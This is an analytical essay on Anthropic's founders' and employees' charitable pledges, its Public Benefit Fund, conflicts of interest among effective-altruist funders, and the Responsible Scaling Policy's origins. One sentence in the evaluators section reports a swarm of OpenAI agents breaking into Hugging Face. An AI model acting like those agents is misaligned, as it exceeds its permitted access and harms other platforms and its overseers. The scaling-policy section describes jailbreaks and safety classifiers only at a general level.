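If a signatory didn't donate, Giving What We Can could do little except remove them from its list. It has removed Sam Bankman-Fried, though for fraud rather than for failing to donate.

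### The founders' 80%

The co-founders' pledge was public by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion. At that estimate, 80 percent of the seven founders' combined wealth is about $21 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus has since made a better calculation possible. Financial Express reproduced the seven founders' shareholdings, which range from 241 million to 245 million shares each and total 1.70 billion. At $83 a share, these are worth $141 billion, and 80% of that is $113 billion. The Associated Press, in its article for WFTV, gives $112 billion. The share count used for the $113 billion figure includes some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes for other people, and it predates the founders' sales in the listing.

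Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $1.4 billion to the pledge. The table applies the founders' current number of shares to a range of prices. The first four prices come from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, which adjusted them for the ten-for-one split.

| Date | Price per share | Value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $8 billion |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $19 billion |
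| February 2026 | $25.91 | $35 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $80 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $113 billion |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $132 billion |
| Close on 27 November | $91.88 | $125 billion |
| If the offer price halved | $41.50 | $56 billion |

The fall in the last row is plausible, since Truist found that falls of that size are common in the first year after a very large listing.

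According to Infobae, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the pledge is voluntary, that the founders can revoke it and that it has no timetable. American courts have sometimes enforced a promise to a particular charity that had relied on it, but the founders promised to give to charity in general, so it is hard to see who could sue.

Accounts also differ on whether the founders pledged 80% of their equity or 80% of their wealth, and the difference grows as they sell shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei sold shares to investors at $25.91 each in April 2026, and all seven founders sold shares in November. They can keep all the cash from those sales if the pledge covers only the shares they still own, but if it covers their wealth, they owe charity 80% of whatever they haven't spent.

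I think the founders probably mean to keep the promise. Three of them signed the 10% pledge, Amodei while he was still a student, and a founder who gave away 80% at the offer price would still have about $4 billion. But they have reasons to wait. Founders lose the votes attached to any shares they give away, and a founder who sells too many shares also loses his or her place in Founder LLC. If gifts count as sales under that rule, a founder might have to choose between keeping the pledge and keeping that place.

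### Matching employees' gifts

When an employee gives vested shares to charity, Anthropic adds non-voting Class N shares of its own. The ratio is three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. According to the prospectus, as reported by Protos, the lower ratio applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024.

For example, an employee hired in 2023 who donates 1,000 shares worth $83 each gives up $83,000, and the charity gets $332,000. If the employee had been hired in 2025, the charity would get $166,000.

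TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might have to add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged. If the company matches every pledge at either three to one or one to one, about two thirds of the pledged stock belongs to employees who get the three-to-one match. It makes sense that these employees have the most to give, because they joined when the shares were cheapest.

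About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching plan. They can change their minds about giving the shares they pledged, and the company owes nothing until they donate them. After that, Anthropic's promise is the firmest of the four. Under the plan's wording for newer staff, the company "will donate" the matching shares, so an employee who has already donated can demand a definite contribution.

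Anthropic has also begun to match its employees' donations. It recorded a $2 billion expense for shares that employees gave in August 2026, and settled it in October with about 28 million Class N shares. Depending on the mix of matching ratios, the employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, so charities or charitable accounts received stock worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in total. Takvim is right that nobody has yet distributed the founders' billions, but employees have already given away some of their shares.

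Pledging shares to charity also gives employees votes. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain special matters. Thezvi worked out from the prospectus that the number each employee holds is almost entirely proportional to the number of shares they have pledged. He also concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, the employees who pledge the most will have the most say in whether to overrule it. They may be the ones who care most about the mission, though they still work for the founders.

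### A fund inside the company

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, a few weeks before the listing. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the board can choose whether to add another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The baseline later turned out to be the offer price, so the board could first add shares at $124.50 a share, when the extra 2% would be worth about $42 billion.

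The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Putting shares into it doesn't give them away, because Anthropic still controls them. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also chose an LLC for their philanthropy, but they own it, rather than Facebook.

A charitable foundation would have had to follow stricter rules. Foundations must pay out a minimum share of their assets every year and file public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express. The minimum is about 5% in the United States, so a foundation with $71 billion would have to distribute around $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic's Fund would not have to distribute anything. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

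Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility. It might make large donations to existing nonprofits, or give cash directly to groups of people harmed by AI, perhaps through job loss. Wolfolds found the research on cash payments encouraging but thought it might be harder to identify who had lost a job because of AI. She also thought such payments should supplement unemployment insurance and retraining, not replace them.

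In place of legal duties, Anthropic has promised to report on the Fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political donations in any country. Both promises are useful, but Anthropic will decide how much to report, and it can still lobby with its other money. Whoever controls Anthropic also controls the Fund, so a buyer of the company could run the Fund with different ideas about what benefits the public.

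The Fund's plans so far are small compared with its assets. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers as the Fund's first announced commitment, though Anthropic had promised that money before it announced the Fund. The $200 million is about 0.3% of the Fund's value at the offer price. Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco in November, but not from the Fund.

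Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that he was hopeful about the announcement but found it too abstract to judge, and would save his excitement until he could see what the Fund was doing. Elon Musk thought Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and pledged one SpaceX share to every American child, worth about $10.5 billion in all. His plan would at least put the shares beyond the company's control, although it too was only a promise when he made it.

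### From a pledge to a grant

Many employees who want to give money away cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price may be very different by then.

Donors often then put their shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that manages money for many donors. They give up the shares permanently and later recommend which charities should get grants from the account. Daffy, one of the providers Anthropic works with, offers this as a simpler alternative to setting up a foundation.

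American tax law favours donating shares directly over selling them and donating the proceeds. Someone who sells shares pays tax on the gain, and an early employee's shares are nearly all gain. Someone who has held shares for more than a year and gives them to a public charity (including a donor-advised fund) owes no tax on the gain and can usually deduct the shares' full market value from taxable income. The deduction is capped at 30% of the donor's income each year, but donors can carry the unused part forward for five more years. An employee who earns $1 million a year and gives $10 million in shares could therefore deduct at most $1.8 million over the six years, and would save more by avoiding tax on the gain than from the deduction.

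The donor gets these benefits when the shares enter the account, and US law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A founder could put billions into a donor-advised fund and truthfully say the pledge had been kept, while charities waited years for the money. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, which sells these accounts, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors because they can already see what AI is doing.

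Choosing where to give also takes time, and most new donors have demanding jobs. Several advisory groups close to effective altruism hope to help them. Coefficient Giving runs funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare, and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. Some Anthropic employees have also invited charities to the company's San Francisco offices for help planning their giving.

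Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. He has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his relationships with the advisers may matter more. He said that anyone known to be about to become a billionaire can expect many people to approach them.

Charities have begun to prepare. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through mobile phones and sells phones for about $15 to recipients who lack one, usually deducting the price from their first payment. It spent part of 2026 arranging a supply of many more phones so that a shortage would not stop it from expanding.

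Other donors have already changed how they give because they expect this money. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if charities he supported would soon have far more money, a dollar given before then was worth more than one given afterwards. Coefficient Giving seems to agree. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", and its chief executive said it wanted to spend faster. This reasoning is sound if the pledges are kept, but if they aren't, donors who gave sooner will have less left when charities need it.

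### How earlier pledges have gone

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Its members promise to give away at least half of their wealth, but the pledge is no more enforceable than the Anthropic founders' promise. A study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, found that the combined wealth of the original American members had risen by 283% in 15 years, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of what they gave went to private foundations, which can hold the money for decades.

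A 283% rise is about 9% a year, after whatever the members gave away, and it doesn't prove that they were stingy. If a founder has $20 billion in shares that rise 9% a year and gives away 5% of what is left each year, then after 20 years the founder has given away about $28 billion and still has about $40 billion. To meet an 80% pledge, founders of a growing company have to give much faster than the minimum a foundation must pay out.

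Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Donors who think the next decade will decide humanity's future have little reason to spread their giving over a century by endowing a foundation.

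Founders can make their pledges legally binding. Founders Pledge, a charity that developed alongside effective altruism in London, asks entrepreneurs to make a binding promise to give away part of what they receive when they sell their companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna went further and moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit before the listing. Anthropic's founders could sign a binding agreement or transfer some of their shares now, and either step would be better evidence that they will give the money away than another statement of intent.

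Forecasters have mostly added up what donors intend to give. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in a widely read post in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. TechCrunch's figure of about $156 billion covers the Fund, employees' pledges and the match, but leaves out the founders' 80% pledge, which would add $129 billion at the same share price.

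All these sums depend on finding buyers for the shares. The 3.0 billion pledged shares are about three times as many as Anthropic sold in the largest listing in history, so charities could sell them only over several years or at lower prices. Recipients also need to be able to use the money well. Kumar Garg, head of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money is "not an automatic step".

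When Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, charities lost grants they had counted on from his FTX Foundation, and some had to return money they had already received. Kaufman points out that employees acquired their Anthropic shares legitimately, so nobody could claw back gifts already made even if AI companies crashed. Charities that spend only what they have received are therefore fairly safe, but those that hire staff because of a pledge risk losing money they are counting on, as FTX's grantees did.

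### How much will go to effective altruist causes?

Transformer argues that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where employees' money goes. The three co-founders who signed the 10% pledge account for about $49 billion of the 80% pledge at the offer price. Daniela Amodei, who has not signed, is married to a co-founder of GiveWell. Most of the advisers competing for new donors come from the movement. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions pointed to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, thinks charities that already know the newly rich will benefit most, which favours groups whose staff have attended the same conferences as these donors for years.

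Other evidence suggests much of the money will go elsewhere. About half of the employees take part in the match, but only about 1% have signed the 10% pledge. Some of the rest may sympathise with effective altruism, but many will probably give to a university, a church or a local hospital, as rich Americans usually do. At least one co-founder planned to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Few effective altruists would choose that programme over a charity that distributes malaria nets. Daniela Amodei has said she expects Anthropic's success to support research on diseases and help people everywhere share in the prosperity AI creates. The Fund, more than a quarter of the total, will follow the company's priorities, and Anthropic has talked most about workers who lose their jobs.

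McGarry doubts that effective altruism has "dramatically upset the apple cart" in philanthropy. She could be right about philanthropy as a whole even if Transformer is right about the movement, because the movement's budget is much smaller. The founders' and employees' pledges and the match, excluding the Fund, come to about $180 billion at the offer price. If a tenth of that went to causes effective altruists favour, those causes would get $18 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed in its history.

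The money may not be spread evenly among those causes. Peter Singer sees a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals, and Takvim lists animal welfare among employees' main interests. Many early employees joined because they thought making AI safe was the most important work they could do, so AI safety may be their first choice for donations too. But it may be the hardest of these causes to expand quickly. GiveDirectly can use another billion dollars by reaching more households, while a research group has to find people who can do the research. Anthropic is trying to hire many of the same people.

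## Conflicts of interest among funders, charities and companies

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund more AI safety work than any other private donors, and they were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but a rise in the share price could still mean more money for the causes they support. A newer conflict is that some charities that judge Anthropic now hope for large gifts from its employees.

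### Shares, relationships and hoped-for gifts

People have a conflict of interest when something they want for themselves or someone close to them could interfere with a judgment they are supposed to make fairly, even if it doesn't. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, which is sensible because outsiders can rarely tell whether a private interest changed a decision.

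The most familiar conflict of interest is a financial stake. Investors in Anthropic gain when the company does well, and they can end the conflict by selling their stake. A conflict that comes from a personal relationship is harder to end. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, and his former colleagues at the funder still decide which AI safety groups get grants.

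A charity can also depend on gifts it has not yet received. Managers who expect Anthropic employees to pay for next year's expansion have a reason not to annoy those employees, even if the charity owns no shares and none of its staff have friends at the company. The managers have nothing to declare until a gift arrives, and they may not notice that they have softened a report.

### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

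Suppose a donor owns shares in one AI company and funds a group that tests models from that company and its rivals. A harsh report on the company could lower the value of the donor's shares, while a harsh report on a rival could raise it. If the donor also funds campaigns for regulation, the donor would profit most from rules that the company already meets and its rivals do not. These interests could influence the group's work even if the donor gives no instructions, because its staff know who pays them.

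Moskovitz was roughly in this position from 2021, when he invested in Anthropic's first funding round, until early 2025. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of AI safety throughout, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, then moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said this would let them put any "significant financial return back into philanthropy" and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) also reported that the vehicle would reinvest the returns. Neither the couple nor their foundation, Good Ventures, owns a stake in OpenAI.

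The transfer removed the prospect of personal profit, which mattered less for this couple than for most investors. They had already said they wanted to give away the vast majority of their fortune, so charities would probably have received most of the gain anyway. Donors like these are more likely to be tempted by the good the extra money could do, and that temptation remains as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares.

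If the nonprofit has sold none of its Anthropic shares, its stake was worth either about $2.9 billion or about $7.4 billion at the $83 listing price, depending on which share price Forbes used for the estimate it published in November 2025. The lower figure assumes $14.10, the price in Anthropic's latest funding round at the time, adjusted for the later split. The higher figure assumes the March 2025 price of $5.61. Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so either sum would pay for more than a year of its grants. At the time of the estimate, however, the stake was only about 2.5% of the couple's wealth.

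The couple's spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, according to an Associated Press article on WFTV that relayed a New York Times report. Outsiders therefore cannot check who controls it, whether it has sold any shares or whom it funds. The couple could answer much of the remaining criticism by publishing the nonprofit's name and accounts.

### Evaluators, campaigners and trustees

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). A damaging report on OpenAI could have helped Anthropic, in which Coefficient's main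 donors had invested.

There is no evidence that this conflict influenced Redwood. OpenAI chose the group, presumably knowing who funded it, and had reason to avoid a reviewer it thought hostile. A review of Anthropic by a group with the same funder would be a harder test of the reviewer's independence, because the company under review could benefit from the conflict.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reported that she has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The motive she alleges is possible, since a pause would hurt Anthropic's share price.

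But Tuna's views could explain the refusal equally well. She compares AI to nuclear power, where she thinks early accidents led the United States to regulate the industry almost out of existence. She believes more thoughtful rules would have prevented those accidents and left more room for innovation. Someone with this view would prefer good regulation to a halt. By early 2025, Good Ventures had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and work on whether AI systems might be sentient, neither of which was an obvious threat to Anthropic. A shareholder can also back campaigns that would cost him money. Jaan Tallinn, who owns more than 1% of Anthropic, has supported both a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

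The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company. Yet at least four of the first five ran organisations that have received money from Open Philanthropy: the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Evidence Action. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funders, have given Evidence Action $200 million, one of their largest grants, according to Coacci.

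These grants gave the trustees a financial connection to one of Anthropic's first investors, which a rule against owning shares does not address. The connection did not necessarily make them lenient, since Open Philanthropy worried about AI risk and might have been pleased to see them confront the company.

### Charities waiting for Anthropic's money

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum began seriously discussing Anthropic's wealth in December 2025. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) observed that many people working in AI knew the movement and had begun donating to its causes or intended to. In February 2026, Sam Anschell of Coefficient urged organisations to expect more press attention and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct".

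Users soon began to discuss how the money might affect the charities that received it. One predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Another worried that the movement would criticise Anthropic too little and OpenAI too harshly, and slant its policy proposals in Anthropic's favour.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 recommended that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and required that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer could therefore meet the requirement and still get much of its budget from employees who own shares in the company.

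A forum essay published about a week after Transformer's article explained how this could skew the field even if no group changed its findings to please donors. Anthropic employees would tend to fund work that fits with the company's continued growth, such as safety tests that feed into its policies, and give less to groups that want the company to slow down. After some years, the groups they favored would be larger and better known.

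The essay also predicts that within five years, wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. By its own account, the essay would be wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

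The prediction about growth is a weak test, since donors may ignore a campaign just because they think it won't work. The author also conceded that Anthropic's employees hold varied views and that some might fund its critics. But the comparison with medicine is hard to dismiss, because a drug company that pays for the institute assessing its drugs creates a conflict of interest even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

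How much a charity's silence about Anthropic matters depends on what the charity does. An AI safety group that avoids criticising the company fails at part of its job. Nobody relies on a malaria or animal welfare charity to judge AI companies, so its silence does the public little harm. Such charities are more likely to change what they work on. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is", and warns that other causes can be neglected.

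Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be a main channel for their giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That has been fair so far, since most of Coefficient's money came from Moskovitz's fortune, but it may become less accurate if Anthropic's employees give through it on the scale that people expect.

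Philanthropies are already talking to potential donors at AI companies, according to The Information. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that many effective altruists learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder when FTX collapsed. He expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role, and says his charity has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" in approaching people.

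On the forum, someone who works with major donors warned that hundreds of charities might pitch to the same few dozen employees, that some charities would be tempted to disguise their aims, and that the employees would learn to distrust everyone. The writer suggested that donors rely on fund managers they trust. Critics replied that this would concentrate power among a few dozen people with similar opinions, and one objected that the advice looked self-interested even though the writer had declared a conflict of interest.

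### Journalists with the same funders

Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI that regularly reports on Anthropic. Transformer disclosed this funding in its March 2026 article about the employees' wealth. It also disclosed that its publisher, Tarbell, had received donations from Longview Philanthropy and from Jeff Kaufman, whom the article quoted.

Putting each disclosure next to the name it concerns is good practice, because readers can apply it to the sentence they are reading. But readers also need to know that Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic to see why the funding matters for coverage of the company. The article named Coefficient and Longview among the organisations well placed to handle Anthropic employees' donations, so it could have brought business to the publication's own funders. This was probably unavoidable, since an honest account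 of the subject had to mention them.

The article also included Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, which an editor anxious to please the funder could easily have left out. That is good evidence of this article's independence, but readers cannot know which stories a publication decides not to pursue. Transformer would need other sources of income to reassure them about that.

### Why the same people keep appearing

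Defenders of these arrangements say that few people understand AI risk well enough to judge the work, and that those people are bound to know one another. One grantmaker at Coefficient estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, a year in which it handled more than $140 million in grants. A rule excluding anyone with a friend at an AI company might leave the decisions to people who cannot tell good research from bad.

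Connections can also improve decisions. Coefficient Giving says its staff's close ties to the groups it funds can give them useful context. Berger argues that outside groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. If he is right, refusing every conflicted donor would leave far fewer outside checks on AI companies.

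This is a good reason to let well-connected experts advise, but not to let them make decisions unsupervised. An outsider with auditing experience doesn't need to know much about AI to ask whether a grant went to a friend. The field is also small partly because one foundation supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money in early 2025. Researchers who disagreed with that foundation had fewer places to work, and the next generation of experts is likely to share its assumptions.

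### Which safeguards address which conflicts

Each of the usual safeguards works better against some conflicts than others:

| Safeguard | Owning shares | Personal relationships | Hoping for future gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns others | Warns others | Hard to use before a gift arrives |
| Recusal (stepping aside from a decision) | Works for one official | Works if an unconnected person can decide | A charity cannot step aside from its own budget |
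| Divestment | Ends the conflict if the owner sells | No effect | No effect unless the donors sell too |
| Several independent funders | Donor keeps the conflict, but charities need that donor less | Gives charities somewhere else to apply | Makes it cheaper to offend any one donor |

Coefficient relies mainly on disclosure and recusal. Employees who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and relevant financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do. It may tell the people approving the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the employee from the investigation. The policy also discourages employees from joining grantees' boards and bans them from trading in the shares of certain companies.

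These are sensible rules for employees, and stronger than the disclosures that accompanied the 2017 OpenAI grant. But the public summary contains no specific rule about investments held by the donors whose money they distribute. Recusal would also be awkward for directors. At least one public list of Coefficient's directors still included Karnofsky in 2026, more than a year after he joined Anthropic. If he remains a director, he could recuse himself whenever the board discussed Anthropic, but a large share of AI safety grants affect the company in some way.

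Divestment works best when owners sell their shares and spend the money or reinvest it elsewhere. That was difficult while Anthropic was private, but the stock market listing should make it easier for the couple's nonprofit to sell. Employees could also give up their shares irrevocably. One employee wrote that owning shares did not much affect their decisions, but that they had considered committing all their shares to charity so that Anthropic would have at least one visibly unbiased employee. Such a gift would remove the personal profit, though the employee might still want the chosen charities to receive as much as possible.

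Having several funders best protects a group that reviews AI companies, because the group can then survive losing one. Many AI safety groups have instead received about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that the organisation had more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million. That makes Coefficient less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but a charity that Coefficient rejects still has to find a different grantmaker.

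Charities funded by many Anthropic employees may be less independent than charities funded by the same number of unrelated donors. The employees can disagree about which charities to support, but they hold the same stock, and a fall in its price would shrink all their gifts at once. Governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur, which have begun to fund work on AI, have less of this problem. A group that reviews Anthropic could refuse gifts from its staff, or accept only money paid several years in advance, so that donors could not quickly punish it for a critical report.

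## Whether the ties changed what the companies did

People from effective altruism had a traceable effect on at least one important document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of safety policy in 2023 and led the 2026 revision, in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Competition, politics or the founders' own beliefs explain most of Anthropic's other decisions about as well as its ties to effective altruism do.

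### What would count as influence

A tie influenced a decision if the company would have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done with different investors and founders, so any claim of influence includes a guess. The guess is especially hard because the founders themselves feared advanced AI, and an investor who asked them to be careful may have asked for something they already planned to do.

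The most direct evidence of influence is a record of someone with a tie proposing a step that the company then took. Difficult steps are also better evidence than easy, popular ones, which companies take for many reasons. Suppose nine in ten AI companies with effective altruist ties would publish a safety policy, and eight in ten without them would too. A published policy is then almost no evidence of influence. If nine in ten companies with the ties would delay a profitable model over safety, but only two in ten without them would, a delay is much better evidence.

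Records of effective altruists influencing company decisions are hard to find, because executives who avoid the label are unlikely to credit an effective altruist with a decision. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* describes trusting the company less to be honest about more important matters after it was evasive about its ties to effective altruism.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said it had waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Briefly's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* attributes the decision to Dario Amodei, who was worried about the risks. Anthropic had not yet set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust had no part in the decision.

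The delay looks like a large sacrifice now, since Claude might have become the world's best-known chatbot without it. It probably looked smaller at the time, because even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. A company with few employees and no product also had ordinary reasons to wait.

Effective altruists' money may have mattered more than their advice. The funding round that Sam Bankman-Fried dominated closed that April, so Anthropic could afford a delay and go without revenue for a while, even if no investor asked for one.

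Some investors may also have expected Anthropic to hold back. In late 2025, a critic of the company wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, had understood Amodei to promise that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only second-best ones. If Amodei said this to win investors over, Anthropic held Claude back partly in return for their money.

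Several Anthropic employees reportedly said later that this had never been an explicit commitment. Whatever Amodei promised, the restraint did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its rivals on most common tests.

### The scaling policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Models of the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time,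 it would have to pause.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching the idea of a responsible scaling policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was then one of Anthropic's trustees. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy. Karnofsky did not work there yet, but he was married to its president. Among the decisions considered here, this is the clearest documented case of people close to effective altruism influencing a company's rules.

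Anthropic's board had the formal authority to decide, and it also had to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. The Trust had not yet elected any directors, so the trustees could advise the board but could not outvote or replace it.

Karnofsky's best example of the policy changing what Anthropic did concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built separate AI filters, called classifiers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In addition to the research, this required engineers to build the filters into Anthropic's products without making them slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would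 not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy.

He is judging his own work, but he admits to doubts about it, which makes his claim about the filters easier to believe. He is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, and he worries that the policy's focus on preventing theft of the company's models drew attention away from duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

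The policy constrained Anthropic less when a requirement was harder to meet. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls the change minor. About a week later the company released its first model under that standard. Loosening the rule may have been sensible, but the timing suggests that Anthropic partly adjusted the standard to fit the security it had.

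Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to effective altruism for publishing a policy. The British government was asking leading AI companies for their safety policies before a summit that November, and business customers like suppliers that seem careful.

### Companies with weaker ties

Anthropic (2026) says its Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within a few months. OpenAI published its version in December 2023, the month after most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman left its board. DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did. They include Meta and Amazon, whose leaders have no comparable ties to effective altruism.

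Companies without ties to effective altruism have also published safety frameworks. The ties may still have mattered, because those companies could copy a design that Karnofsky, METR and Anthropic had already worked out. If they did, the movement influenced companies it had no ties to, and what those companies did is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without the movement. Governments also helped the idea spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, so later adopters may have been following that promise rather than Anthropic's example.

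Companies' actions under their frameworks would be a better comparison than the documents. Karnofsky thinks most of these policies' effect depends on employees who take them seriously, and that a company without such employees would abandon a pledge once it became expensive. If he is right, Anthropic's many recruits from the AI safety community matter more than the wording of its policy. However, some competitors have also built filters against biological weapons, so companies without strong ties to the movement are concerned about that risk too.

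### California's AI bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. It would also have let the state sue a developer for careless practices before they caused harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored the bill.

Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It wanted the state to penalise companies for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them. It also opposed a new agency to set safety requirements, arguing that the field was too young to have established best practices. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. Newsom vetoed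 the bill.

The forum critic counted nine requests in Anthropic's main letter about the bill. Lawmakers fully granted five of them and partly granted three. Citing anonymous sources, the critic claimed that Anthropic's leaders had tried to kill the bill and softened their position only because their staff objected. The critic also claimed that the company had lobbied hard against requiring cloud providers to identify certain customers, a rule that mattered much more to Amazon than to Anthropic.

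Nobody has publicly confirmed these accounts. If they are true, worried employees and Amazon, a large investor, pressed Anthropic in opposite directions, and neither needed a vote to do so. The employees' pressure would be evidence that hiring from the AI safety community changed what the company did. Amazon's pressure would show that its non-voting shares and computing power gave it some influence too.

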